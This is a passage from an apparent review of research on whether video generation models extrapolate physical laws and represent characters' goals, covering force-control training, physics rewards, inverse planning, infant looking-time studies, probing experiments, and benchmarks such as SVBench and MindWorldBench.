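Human judges compared these clips with clips from the original model, which was given a text description of the wind. They preferred the new model for following the force 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of scene, but preferred its physics only 48% to 53% of the time. The training added control over motion that CogVideoX could already generate, but did not make the motion more realistic.

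The transfer depended on variety in the training clips. When each clip contained one flag instead of up to 64, the model generated campfire smoke that did not respond to the wind and people's arms that billowed like cloth. Leaving words such as "wind" and "breeze" out of the training captions also caused more failures, which again suggests that the training worked by connecting the new input to what the model had already learned.

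A second version of the add-on takes as input a push at a chosen point. In its clips, the distance a ball rolls grows linearly with the force, and a soccer ball rolls farther than a bowling ball at every force tested. A rule would produce this pattern, but so would interpolation, because the training clips showed both kinds of ball, with the bowling ball four times as heavy, under forces from the same scale of 0 to 1. Gillman and colleagues showed that force control carries over to new objects and materials, but did not show that it carries over to stronger forces. In a follow-up, *Goal Force* (2026), the user specifies the force an object should end up receiving, and the model generates the events leading up to it. *Goal Force* also trained its model on simple simulated examples and reports transfer to scenes with tools and people, which again changes the scene but not the physical range.

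### Rewarding constant acceleration

*What about gravity in video generation?* puts part of Newton's laws into the training objective. It also starts from Open-Sora 1.2, trains it on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fall, fly or slide on ramps, and gives it the first four frames of each clip to continue, which makes for a fairer test of extrapolation than a single picture. A separate program then measures the optical flow $\phi_t$ between successive generated frames, and further training pushes down

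$$\left\|\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}\right\|^2,$$

which is zero when the velocity changes by the same amount at every step.

This penalty requires constant acceleration but doesn't specify its value. Motion under the Moon's gravity would satisfy it, and so would a stationary object. When the researchers used the penalty alone, objects began to vanish from the clips, since an empty scene has no acceleration errors. They prevented this with a second term that compares the visual features of each generated frame with those of the matching simulated frame. They call this term mass conservation, but it probably also gives the model information about where the object should be, because a frame with the object in the wrong place will have somewhat different features.

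The tests went beyond the training range. For example, ramp slopes were 15° to 45° in training and 45° to 60° in the tests, and objects started uphill at 3 to 4 metres per second in training and 4 to 5 in the tests. The table gives the errors before and after the reward training.

| | Velocity error, in range | Velocity error, out of range | Acceleration error, in range | Acceleration error, out of range |
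|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.279 | 0.423 | 3.32 | 6.15 |
| After | 0.263 | 0.382 | 3.04 | 5.16 |

The reward training lowered the errors more outside the range (10% for velocity and 16% for acceleration) than inside it (6% and 8%), although it used no clips from outside. We would expect this if the model now continued the observed motion in a more rule-like way. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because training with only the second term changed almost nothing inside the range.

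But the effect is small, and the acceleration error outside the range is still about 70% higher than inside. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since the same proportional mistake gives a larger error on a faster object. The contribution of the constant-acceleration penalty is also unclear. Inside the range, a simpler reward for matching the optical flow of the simulated clip cut the acceleration error by 18%, though it did not reduce the velocity error. The out-of-range comparison does not include that reward. The version without the second term had the lowest acceleration error, 2.53, but objects vanished in its clips, so this score can improve while the clips get worse.

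Rewards had a much larger effect on how Lin and colleagues' symbol-based model generated rolling balls. Their reward used each ball's true speed, which is far more precise than a general preference for steady acceleration. Together, the two results support the claim that a training objective can improve extrapolation, at least for simple motion and when the designers can measure the right quantity.

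### Predicting a description along with the pixels

Phantom, the system that Shen and colleagues built, changes what the model predicts. They froze a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 and added a second network of similar design beside it. While Wan predicts the compressed pixels of the coming frames, the second network predicts how V-JEPA 2 would describe those frames, and the two exchange information through attention. Training minimises

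$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_v+\alpha\,\mathcal L_z,$$

where $\mathcal L_v$ is the error on the pixels' compressed form and $\mathcal L_z$ the error on the description. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows, and the program resets it whenever the second term begins to dominate.

Phantom's training set was about 400,000 ordinary videos with no special emphasis on physics. Phantom raised Wan's physical-commonsense score from 25.2 to 37.9 on VideoPhy, but only from 69.2 to 71.7 on VideoPhy-2. On Physics-IQ, Phantom scored 29.6 from a single opening frame, compared with 22.1 for Wan. A model that used velocity should do better with several opening frames, but Phantom's score dropped to 27.5. The frozen Wan model was not originally trained to take several frames, which may explain the drop.

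None of these benchmarks holds back a range of speeds or heights from training, so we can't tell from the scores whether Phantom extrapolates. Phantom also has a large extra network and more training than unmodified Wan, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the V-JEPA description. Shen and colleagues call this description a latent physical state, but it isn't a list of positions, speeds and masses. In the probing study by Punzo and colleagues, a newer V-JEPA model did as well on one physics benchmark with the frames in random order as in the correct order.

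Phantom's clips were also less varied, with a diversity score of 46.0 compared with Wan's 64.7. Shen and colleagues suggest that impossible events inflated Wan's diversity score. Or Phantom may produce typical motions more often, which would improve its commonsense score even if it had learned no general rule.

*FluidGen* (2026) uses a more explicit physical quantity, velocity. Its model generates a video of a fluid together with a velocity for every pixel, and later training rewards clips whose velocities score well on physical measures. Training therefore doesn't need a separate program to measure motion. But the reward applies directly only to the velocities, so it improves the picture only to the extent that the picture matches them.

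Esmati and colleagues found a signal of physical plausibility inside ordinary generators, which is a reason to expect such objectives to help. But if clips improve after the extra training, the model may have learned a new association rather than begun to use information it already encoded. To tell which happened for a rolling ball, researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal representation of the ball's speed both before and after that training.

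### Laws that the designers supply

Among systems from 2026, Yang, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Least-Action-Guided Diffusion for Physical Extrapolation*, report some of the clearest extrapolation. Their method assumes that a diffusion model is unreliable outside its training range. When the requested condition $c$ is unfamiliar, they run the network at the nearest familiar condition instead,

$$c'=\arg\min_{\hat c\,\in\,\mathcal C_{\text{train}}} d(c,\hat c),$$

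where $d$ is a distance between conditions. In effect, they choose the nearest case on purpose and then correct it.

The correction uses the principle of least action. Physicists assign each possible path of a system a number called the action, and on the true path small changes leave this number almost unchanged. For an object of mass $m$ in free fall, with height $h$ and momentum $p$, the action is

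$$\mathcal A=\int p\,dh-\left(\frac{p^2}{2m}+mgh\right)dt.$$

The program shifts the generated path slightly in many directions, measures how much the action changes, and adjusts the path to make those changes as small as possible. It runs up to 40,000 rounds of adjustment for free fall.

In the paper's units, the training data covered gravity from 5 to 15 and times up to 2, while the tests used gravity of 2 and 30 and times up to 4. The corrected paths still followed the exact solution. In another test, the network learned the airflow around wings tilted by up to 10° and was then tested at 30°, where the true lift coefficient was 3.20. The nearest case the network had learned gave 1.30, and the correction raised this to 3.00.

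The designers supplied the whole law. They wrote down the action, including the requested value of $g$, and for the wing a flow formula in which the correction adjusts a single number. The network provides only a starting guess. It works with positions and momenta or with flow fields instead of pixels, so a video version would first have to identify the objects and determine which law applies to them.

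As a baseline in this study, Yang and colleagues trained a conventional network with a penalty for breaking the governing equations. It was accurate inside the training range but drifted away from the true motion outside it, and its lift coefficient at 30° was 0.32. Including the correct law in the training objective did not make this network follow the law elsewhere. One small network with one choice of penalty weights doesn't settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that a physics-based objective produces a general rule.

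In video, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *MotionCore*, divide the work in a similar way. Their program estimates the objects in the first picture, a simulator works out how they move, and a frozen version of Wan draws the result. Between collisions, the simulator updates an object's position $\mathbf p$ from its velocity $\mathbf v$ by

$$\tilde{\mathbf p}=\mathbf p+\Delta t\,\mathbf v+\tfrac12\Delta t^2\,\mathbf g+\text{a learned correction}.$$

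The simulator uses a written formula to calculate how objects exchange momentum in collisions, and trained networks to adjust friction and bounciness within fixed limits. Gravity and the collision law were built in, although the abstract describes the simulator as learned. Wang and colleagues themselves say that for simulators of this kind, "extrapolation to unseen physical regimes remains a separate question".

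*NEWTON* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and adds a planner that can call a program to compute, for example, the path of a projectile. In *PhysVid*, Pathak, Arani and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a physical description of each short stretch of a clip, and train the generator to follow it. These can be sensible ways to make better videos, but like the coordinate-based model with its built-in stepping equations, they are weak evidence about what a generator can learn from video, because much of the physics comes from other sources.

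### When coverage is enough

An engineer may not care whether a generator has learned a rule, because interpolation will give the right answers if the training clips include everything a robot will meet. Many physical quantities in a home also stay within a narrow range. For example, gravity hardly varies, and cups seldom fall from more than two metres. The share of rejected clips fell from 67% to 10% when Kang and colleagues added templates, which suggests that a model doesn't need to see every combination of objects.

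Larger models and longer training also bring predictable gains. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained video diffusion models from scratch on driving footage and fitted a curve to their errors. The curve predicted the validation loss of a 9-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%, though that model was eight times as large as any used to fit the curve.

This is good evidence about ordinary driving, but validation loss is an average, and rare events hardly affect it. Suppose a type of event happens once in every 100,000 hours of driving. A training set of 5,500 hours has about a 5% chance of containing it, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will encounter it about once a day. The model could have an excellent average loss without having trained on anything similar. Developers can simulate rare events, but only those they think of, and the simulator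 has to get the physics right.

The number of examples needed to cover every combination also grows quickly with the number of relevant quantities. Thirteen values for each of four quantities make about 30,000 combinations, while thirteen values for each of ten make about 138 billion. A model that can recombine familiar pieces needs far fewer examples if the pieces interact in familiar ways.

Whether a model has learned a rule or memorized examples matters most when one thing changes and the rest stays the same. In ordinary footage, large boxes tend to be heavy and cars tend to brake near red lights. A model can predict well from these associations until a robot lifts a large empty box or a car brakes on an open road. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a model that has learned a law should adjust the motion to whatever value of a quantity such as gravity is requested, while one that has memorized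 typical motions falls back on them when the request is unusual. The generators they tested barely responded even to requests for common values of gravity.

Planning adds to the problem. A robot that uses a generator to compare a thousand possible actions will choose the one with the best predicted result. Some predictions will be wrong, and the robot is more likely to choose an action if the error makes its result look better than it would be. The robot may therefore choose actions that the training data cover badly, even if most of the actions it considered were familiar. Developers can add footage of a mistake to the training set only after the robot has made it.

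## What would show that a generator computes a character's goal

A robot that works in a home has to predict how people will move as well as how objects will, and people's movements depend on what they are trying to do. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, count intent among the causes that are "invisible in terms of pixels" but still drive what happens in a scene. For example, a woman's hand moves toward a cup because she wants the cup, but the frames don't show what she wants.

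When a generated clip of a woman reaching for a cup looks right, the weakest claim is that the generator reproduces typical gestures. Its training videos contain many examples of hands closing on nearby cups. A stronger claim is that the generator uses a variable for what the character wants. Its activations would then differ between a woman who wants the cup and one who wants the sugar bowl beside it, and this difference would guide her hand. The strongest claim is that the generator has a goal of its own, an outcome it steers toward regardless of what the characters want.

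Evidence that a generator represents a character's goal is not evidence that the generator has a goal of its own. Suppose it generates a video of a cat chasing a mouse and has a variable for what each animal is trying to do. The generator cannot have adopted both goals, because the cat is trying to catch the mouse and the mouse is trying to escape. For clips to be evidence of the generator's own goal, those from many unrelated prompts would have to tend toward the same outcome, and reach it another way when a prompt ruled out the usual one.

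### Working out a goal from behaviour

The standard account of how an observer works out what someone wants is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that every action has a cost and that people usually, though not always, take the cheapest way to their goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper, write this as

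$$P(a\mid g,w)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,Q_{g,w}(a)\right),$$

where $a$ is an action, $g$ the goal and $w$ the surroundings, including any walls. The value $Q$ is higher when the action leaves a cheaper way to the goal. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action, and at $\beta=0$ the choice is random. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around, from the probability of actions given a goal to the probability of a goal given actions:

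$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_n,w)\propto P(g\mid w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid g,w).$$

Suppose a mouse stands between two pieces of food, A on its left and B on its right, and an observer considers them equally likely goals. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let a step toward the goal have a value of 1 and a step away from it a value of −1. If the mouse wants A, it steps left with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-1}}\approx0.88,$$

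and if it wants B, it steps left with probability 0.12. After one step to the left, the probability that it wants A is therefore 0.88. After two steps it is $0.88^2/(0.88^2+0.12^2)$, or about 0.98.

The same movement can suggest different goals in different surroundings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot moving through a room toward one of three marked places, including A and B. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of taking the gap, which offered a shortcut to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well. They apparently reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

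A version of inverse planning that let the dot occasionally change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgments. But a much cruder rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved toward, reached 0.96. The cruder rule's largest errors all came from clips with a gap in the wall. An extended version of the rule did badly in another experiment, in which 23 people watched up to four of a dot's routes and then predicted its route from a new starting point. Its correlation with their predictions was only 0.54, compared with 0.96 for a version of inverse planning that could infer a stop on the way.

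Most clips of people walking or reaching can't show whether a generator computes a character's goal, because a model that just continues the current movement would produce nearly the same clip. The useful clips are ones where the best route to the goal first leads away from it, or where the surroundings have changed since the character last acted.

Inverse planning specifies which goal the evidence supports, but not how a brain or a network works it out. Baker and colleagues point out that people might apply a theory of rational action or run their own planning process in reverse, and that the inverse planning models are consistent with either. A generator likewise would not have to calculate the probability of each goal explicitly. It would need a variable that depends on the character's past behaviour and affects what the character does next, roughly as inverse planning describes.

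### What infants expect

Infants cannot rate probabilities, so psychologists show them the same event until they lose interest, then change it and time how long they look. Longer looking suggests that the change surprised them. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the method and later experiments.

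The infants watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then moved the obstacle out of the way. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the ball repeated its jump than when it rolled straight across, although they had watched the jump many times and never seen the straight path. In a control experiment, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump served no purpose, and the difference disappeared. The infants' surprise therefore depended on whether the jump had been an efficient way to reach the other ball, not just on how the two paths looked.

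The inverse-planning model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* gives the same pattern. If the ball had been jumping over an obstacle to reach another ball, the model strongly favours a straight path over another jump once the obstacle is gone. If there was never an obstacle, the model infers a more complicated goal, to reach the other ball by way of a particular point in the air, and rates the two paths about equally.

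Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment tested whether infants connect a reach with its object or its location. Infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest, and then Woodward swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the other toy than when it went to the new place and grasped the same toy. Nine-month-olds did not react this way when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

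Csibra argues that Woodward's result does not establish that infants understand reaching as a way to get the toy, since they might only have associated the hand with that toy. Likewise, a generator that drew the hand following the toy to its new place might have learned only to associate that hand with that toy. Tests with obstacles are harder to pass by association, because the correct movement depends on what is in the way.

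A third design comes closest to a test for generators. Twelve-month-olds watched a large ball chase a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large one had to go around them. When the researchers widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball repeated its detour than if it followed the small one through the gap. The large ball never caught the small one in the clips, so the infants had to infer the goal from the chase.

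Csibra thinks infants can do all this just by relating the action, the surroundings and the end state, without attributing desires or beliefs. This is a sensible standard for a generator too, which could compute a goal without representing anything about the character's mind.

Computer scientists have adapted these designs for machines. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests whether a model predicts that an agent will prefer an object or a location, and that it will move efficiently. According to *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), a study by Stojnić and colleagues found that infants expected actions to be directed at objects, while AI models often predicted that they would be directed at locations. That study predates the generators of 2026, so it provides little evidence about them.

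### A gap in the wall

A similar test for generators can withhold one kind of case from training, as Kang and colleagues did with a range of ball speeds to see how their models would handle those speeds. Suppose every training clip shows a mouse and a piece of cheese on opposite sides of a wall, and the mouse reaches the cheese through a gap at the top. In the test clip, the gap is at the bottom.

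A generator that copies the nearest training clip will send the mouse up to where the gap used to be, then leave it stuck there or move it through solid wall, while one that computes the goal will send it down to the new gap. Suppose the mouse and the cheese are level with each other, each 4 units from the wall, and the old gap was 3 units above that level and the new one is 3 units below. The direct route through the new gap is 5 + 5 = 10 units long. A mouse that first visits the old gap and then follows the wall down to the new one travels 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 units. If inverse planning treats each whole route as one action and weights it by $e^{-\beta \times \text{length}}$, with $\beta=1$, the short route is $e^{16-10}$, or about 400, times as likely as the long one.

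Moving the gap would change the clip under either hypothesis, because the generator has to draw the wall it receives. The test is whether the mouse's path changes too. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) reports a failure on this kind of test with dominoes. Moving one crucial domino should have stopped the chain before it reached a fork. In the generated clips, the dominoes changed in shape and identity, but the chain did not stop before the fork.

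Passing the wall-gap test once would not be enough. A mouse that always heads for an opening would also go down, even if the generator had no variable for the cheese. The test scene is also the training scene turned upside down, so a network that had learned to flip pictures could pass by flipping a remembered path. Putting the gap at some other height would deal with the flipped path, and further changes to the scene would separate heading for openings from going after the cheese:

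| Test scene | Copying the familiar path | Heading for openings | Computing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the bottom | Up, then stuck or through the wall | Down and through the gap | Down and through the gap |
| No wall | Up and over, as before | No clear prediction | Straight to the cheese |
| Cheese on the mouse's side of the wall | Up and through the wall | Through the gap, away from the cheese | Straight to the cheese |
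| One gap near the direct line, one far from it | Toward the top | Through either gap | Through the nearer gap |

A mouse that walked straight through the wall to the cheese would fit none of these columns. The generator would have represented the target but ignored the wall, so it might have failed to model physics rather than the mouse's goal.

Another reason failure on the basic version would be hard to interpret is that, if the gap is always at the top, "go up" fits the training clips as well as "go through the gap to the cheese". In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, colour and shape likewise fitted the training data equally well. A network that learned "go up" would have learned the simpler of two adequate solutions, and might have learned the other from better data. A fairer training set would vary the positions of the gap and the cheese, include clips without a wall, and withhold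 only certain combinations.

The prompt must also not reveal the expected behavior. If it includes the mouse running down to the gap, or if a language model adds this while expanding the prompt, the clip is not evidence that the video generator planned the route. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of social reasoning that includes reaching around an obstacle, used a program to check each prompt and remove any statement of the expected outcome.

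### From falling balls to people's goals

One argument from generators' failures in physics is that their characters' apparent goals probably come from surface statistics. Generators learn physics and behaviour from the same videos, with the same architecture and training objective. Under these conditions, small models did not learn that a ball keeps its speed, and large ones still make two identical balls fall at different rates. These laws are simple, and the opening frames often contain everything needed to apply them. A goal is less visible than a speed and affects movement in more complicated ways, so on this argument it would be odd if a generator had learned to compute goals without learning these laws.

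The argument assumes that goals are harder to learn than laws of motion, which may be false. Gravity is nearly the same in all ordinary footage, so a model can ignore it and predict almost as well by drawing typical falls. But goals vary constantly, even in the same kitchen, where one person reaches for the kettle and another for the phone. A model that ignores this difference will predict badly.

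The example with the mouse gives a rough measure of this loss. Take as the penalty the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right goal, averaged over many clips. With two equally likely goals, a model that ignores the mouse's behaviour has a penalty of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. A model that watches one step and assigns probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 has a penalty of

$$-0.88\ln0.88-0.12\ln0.12\approx0.37.$$

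Training therefore rewards a generator for using evidence about a character's goals, but the generator would gain almost nothing from a variable for gravity if gravity were the same in every training video.

However, a model could get most of the same reward by continuing the character's current movement, without any variable for the goal, since the cruder rule in Baker and colleagues' experiment did almost as well as inverse planning on most clips. Training specifically rewards a goal variable only when the character's current movement doesn't point toward the goal, as at the start of a detour. Ordinary video contains many such moments, but nobody has measured how much they contribute to training. Varied training clips also don't guarantee that a model will learn a general rule. Kang and colleagues trained their models on clips with many ball speeds, and the models still failed at speeds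 outside that range.

A better objection is that a new goal seldom requires a generator to extrapolate. Predicting the motion of a ball that moves faster than any in the training clips does require extrapolation, but showing a woman reaching around a vase for a cup means combining familiar things. Kang and colleagues' tests with new combinations of objects showed that generators are better at combining than at extrapolating. If a generator can recombine goals, obstacles and movements in the same way, it might handle most everyday behaviour correctly while still getting gravity wrong.

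Recombination has limits too, because the mouse's first step in a detour depends on a gap that may be on the other side of the picture. A model that joined small remembered pieces, each correct in its own surroundings, might start the mouse in the wrong direction and be unable to correct the route later. Transformers can connect distant parts of a clip, so their design does not rule out planning a detour. But success with new combinations of colliding objects does not show that they plan one.

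A generator could also represent that the woman wants the cup but fail to draw her fingers closing around the handle. *MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether characters act on their beliefs and desires, correctly notes that a clip showing neither of the two expected actions "does not by itself prove the absence of reasoning". But a generator computes goals in the full sense only if they affect what it draws. If a variable for the cup never changes what the hand does, the generator encodes the goal without using it, as it might encode a ball's speed and still draw the wrong motion.

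The physics results show that training on video can produce convincing clips without the right rule behind them, so a convincing character is not evidence that the generator has a variable for the character's goal. But the results are not enough to conclude, as the argument does, that the variable is missing. The shared training objective is not enough either, because an experiment with simpler models has shown that a network trained only to predict behaviour can develop variables for goals.

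### Looking for goals inside a network

That experiment comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Google trained models on records of agents that had to visit coloured locations in a certain order while avoiding walls and irrelevant colours. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The models learned mainly to predict each agent's next action, and to a lesser extent its next observation. The records did not include the agents' goals.

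On the grid, a linear probe could read the agent's current subgoal from the model's activations. The probe's estimates became more confident as the agent moved, as inverse planning would predict. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small add-on for each subgoal, which changed the activations $e$ at one layer by

$$e\leftarrow e+Ue,$$

where $U$ is a matrix specific to that subgoal. The original model stayed frozen. Switching these add-ons on in the right order made the model carry out longer tasks with a high success rate, including subgoals in orders that appeared nowhere in training.

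This is good evidence that prediction alone can give a network a usable representation of another agent's goal. It is weaker evidence about how the unmodified model uses that representation, because the researchers trained the add-ons with the correct subgoal labels and on records of more skilful behaviour. Subgoals were readable from the middle of the network to its end, but the add-ons controlled the model best in the middle, not at the layer where subgoals were most readable. These models also received action records from small simulated worlds, whereas a video generator must extract both actions and surroundings from pixels.

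*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a grid to cross and trained probes to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space from the model's activations. This tests whether the model has an internal map that includes the goal. Such a map is useful for planning, but a model could have one without using it to choose its moves. The language model was also carrying out the task itself, so the results don't show whether a video generator represents the goal of a character it draws.

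Searches of research papers posted since 2025 found no study that probes a video generator for a character's goal or changes such a goal inside the network. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist. In the closest study found, *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) had Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 generate clips of an elf crossing a maze to reach a gift. Partway through generation, they decoded the model's current estimate of the finished clip and traced the elf's movement. In small mazes, Wan's pattern of movement after 5 of 40 denoising steps was already 93% similar to the final pattern. When they added noise to a half-finished clip and let the model continue, routes differed by at most 25% on their measure, while routes from different seeds differed by 68%.

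These results show that the starting noise largely determines the elf's route, but not that the generator computes a goal. The gift stays in the same place while the route changes from seed to seed, and some routes fail. Newman and colleagues improved the results by scoring many early routes and finishing only the best. Their scoring program receives the positions of the elf, the gift and the obstacles, so the program, not the generator, selects the routes that serve the goal.

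*Target-Aware Video Diffusion Models* (2025) trains a generator to make an actor interact with a target that the user specifies. The training clips showed people, but the model also worked with animals and robotic hands. The paper calls existing image-to-video models "target-unaware", which describes their inputs and behaviour but does not rule out an internal variable for a target. Adding a target as an input also does not show that an ordinary generator would infer one from a character's behaviour.

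The experiment in which Kneifl and colleagues made a left-rolling ball roll right could be adapted to test for goals. An experimenter would film or simulate a mouse that prefers either cheese or a nut, show its preference in the opening frames, and train a probe to read that preference from the model's activations. The position of the food and the mouse's heading would have to vary independently of the preference, or the probe might read those instead. The experimenter would then shift the activations from "cheese" toward "nut" while the model generated the rest of the clip, probably in the first few denoising steps, before the mouse's route is settled.

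A mouse that turned toward the nut would not prove that the generator computes a goal, because the push might contain only a path to the nut's location. To check this, the experimenter could apply the same push in two scenes that differ only in where the gap in the wall is. If the push contained a path, the mouse would move the same way in both scenes and hit the wall in one of them, but if it contained a goal, the mouse would go through the gap in both.

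Even then, the push might work through a part of the network that plays no role in normal generation. *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) tests whether changing a video model's activations can still alter motion after the model has settled on a different outcome. It cites earlier evidence that some interventions of this kind give misleading results about causes. The experimenter would therefore also need to generate clips without the push and remove the difference between "cheese" and "nut" from their activations. If the mouse then went to either food at random but still walked normally and avoided the wall, the generator had been using that difference to direct the mouse.

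## Tests in which a generated character must pursue a goal

Testers can look for signs of a character's goal in finished clips, without examining the network's internals. They describe or show a scene in which the character has a reason to act, leave out the action, and check whether the generated character acts in a way that fits the goal. If it does, this is evidence that the generator uses a variable for what the character wants, but only if there is no simpler explanation. In most tests so far, the training videos may have contained many similar scenes that end the same way, or a language model that rewrites the user's prompt may have added the action before the video generator started.

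### Psychology experiments as prompts

To build SVBench, Peng and colleagues started from thirty experiments in developmental and social psychology. Fifteen of these fit into a clip of 5 to 10 seconds, and the team produced nine prompts for each. In one prompt, a woman repeatedly reaches for a pen under a table while a boy stands nearby and watches. The prompt doesn't include the boy helping, but in a successful clip he notices her difficulty and gets the pen for her.

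Language models wrote the prompts and removed giveaways such as "decides to help". Human judges accepted 86.9% of the edited prompts as fair tests, so about one in eight still revealed the answer or had some other flaw.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered five yes-or-no questions about each clip: whether it shows the behaviour the experiment tests for, whether it follows the prompt, whether the characters act in a socially sensible way, whether cues such as gaze and gesture are clear, and whether the picture is stable. The score is the percentage of yes answers. The table gives the overall score and the score for detour reaching, which means reaching around an obstacle. The last four models in the table have openly available weights.

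| Model | All 15 experiments | Detour reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4 | 62.9 |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| LTX 1.0 | 27.6 | 17.1 |

These scores don't measure how often the character did the right thing. A clip that follows the prompt, has clear cues and looks stable gets 60% even if the character's behaviour is wrong. Sora 2 Pro could have scored its 68.6% for detour reaching whether every clip showed a correct detour or none did.

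The detour scores also seem to come from very few clips. Every score except Wan's is a multiple of 1/35, which suggests seven clips with five answers each. If so, Sora 2 Pro got 24 yes answers and Veo 3.1 got 22, a difference too small to rank them.

Ten people rated 160 of the clips using the same five questions. They ranked the models much as Gemini did, but they were stricter on the two questions about behaviour and more lenient on the three about prompt, cues and picture, so Gemini's scores probably overstate how often the characters behaved correctly.

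A generator could pass most of these experiments by imitating its training videos. In one of the paper's examples, a girl cries on a park bench beside a fallen ice cream, with a woman nearby. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100% on the experiment about comforting someone in distress, but a generator could pass it just by having learned that adults in videos usually comfort crying children. A stricter test would keep the scene and change only the reason to act. For example, the woman by the table could push the pen away on purpose, and the boy should then leave it where it is. SVBench varies how many cues its prompts give, but it doesn't include pairs of scenes like this. The main test also leaves out the classic experiments on false beliefs, because their stories have too many steps for a short clip.

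### The same picture with a different belief

MindWorldBench (2026) includes both the contrast and the false beliefs. In Li and colleagues' main example, a man believes an object is in a box, but the box is empty. He should still open it, because people search where they think an object is.

The opening picture shows the scene, and the prompt states what the character believes, wants or perceives, without naming an action. Each of the 372 pictures comes with two prompts that differ only in this mental state. If the two prompts call for different actions, a model that always generates the same action for a given picture can be right for at most one of them.

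Gemini 3.1 Pro graded whether each clip showed the right action, and its grades matched those of ten human experts on 92% of a sample of 100 clips. Veo 3.1 performed the right action in 59.5% of clips, Kling V3 in 47.2% and Wan 2.6 in 39.0%. The other eight models scored between 11.9% and 29.3%. Yet average ratings for commonsense plausibility were all between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5, so a clip can be believable even when the character does the wrong thing, much as clips in the physics tests could look realistic but fail the measurements. The newest ByteDance model tested was Seedance 1.5 Pro, so the results don't cover Seedance 2.5.

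A clip also fails if it shows neither of the two expected actions. A generator that ignored the mental state but always showed one of the two actions would be right half the time. LTX 2.3 scored 11.9%, so it must often have shown neither action, or shown the wrong one far more often than the right one. Veo scored 59.5%, which over 744 prompts is too far above 50% to be luck, so Veo does respond to what the prompt says about the character's mind.

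The share of pairs in which both clips are right would be better evidence. If $B$ is that share and $O$ the share of pairs with exactly one right clip, then the accuracy over all prompts is

$$A=B+\tfrac12 O,$$

so $B$ cannot be larger than $A$. But Li and colleagues report a $B$ of 51.1% for Wan 2.6, whose accuracy was 39.0%, and of 50.0% for Kling, whose accuracy was 47.2%. These figures cannot come from the same full set of clips. They may come from a smaller sample: Veo's 54.2% is 26 pairs out of 48, and no whole number of pairs out of 372 gives that percentage.

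A second breakdown has a similar problem. In it, Veo kept the scene consistent without performing the right action in 45.6% of clips, and performed the right action without keeping the scene consistent in 8.9%. Since Veo performed the right action in 59.5% of clips overall, it must have done both in 50.6%, but the three shares would then add up to 105.1%. The main table is safer to rely on because it covers all 744 prompts and doesn't have this inconsistency.

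Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to an "Omniscient Bias", in which the character acts on the true state of the world instead of on his own belief. They barely quantify it. To do so, they would have to count how often a character with a false belief went to the object's real location rather than doing something else or nothing. Their figures suggest that the effect is small, at least in Veo, whose accuracy was 58.3% for beliefs, 58.6% for perceptions and 61.6% for desires. A strong bias should have produced a wider gap, because a character who knew everything would often act wrongly when he was supposed to hold a false belief or to have missed something, but would have no trouble acting on his desires.

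The name also overstates what a generator needs to do. If the object is in view, a generator that ignored the sentence about the man's belief would move his hand to the object without attributing any knowledge to him, because hands in videos usually reach for visible things.

Success also has a simple explanation. If one prompt mentions a red box and the other a blue one, a generator will pass both by moving the character toward whichever box the prompt mentions. Because the prompt states the belief or desire, the test shows at most that a generator can depict a character pursuing a goal given in words. Inferring what a character wants from its behaviour alone would be harder.

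### Finding a way through a maze

Mazes are easier to score, because a program can follow the character and detect every wall it crosses. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and asked for a clip in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green circle. They made ten clips for each of 50 random 5-by-5 mazes. For 78% of the mazes, the red circle reached the green one without an illegal move in at least one clip, compared with 14% for the previous model, Veo 2.

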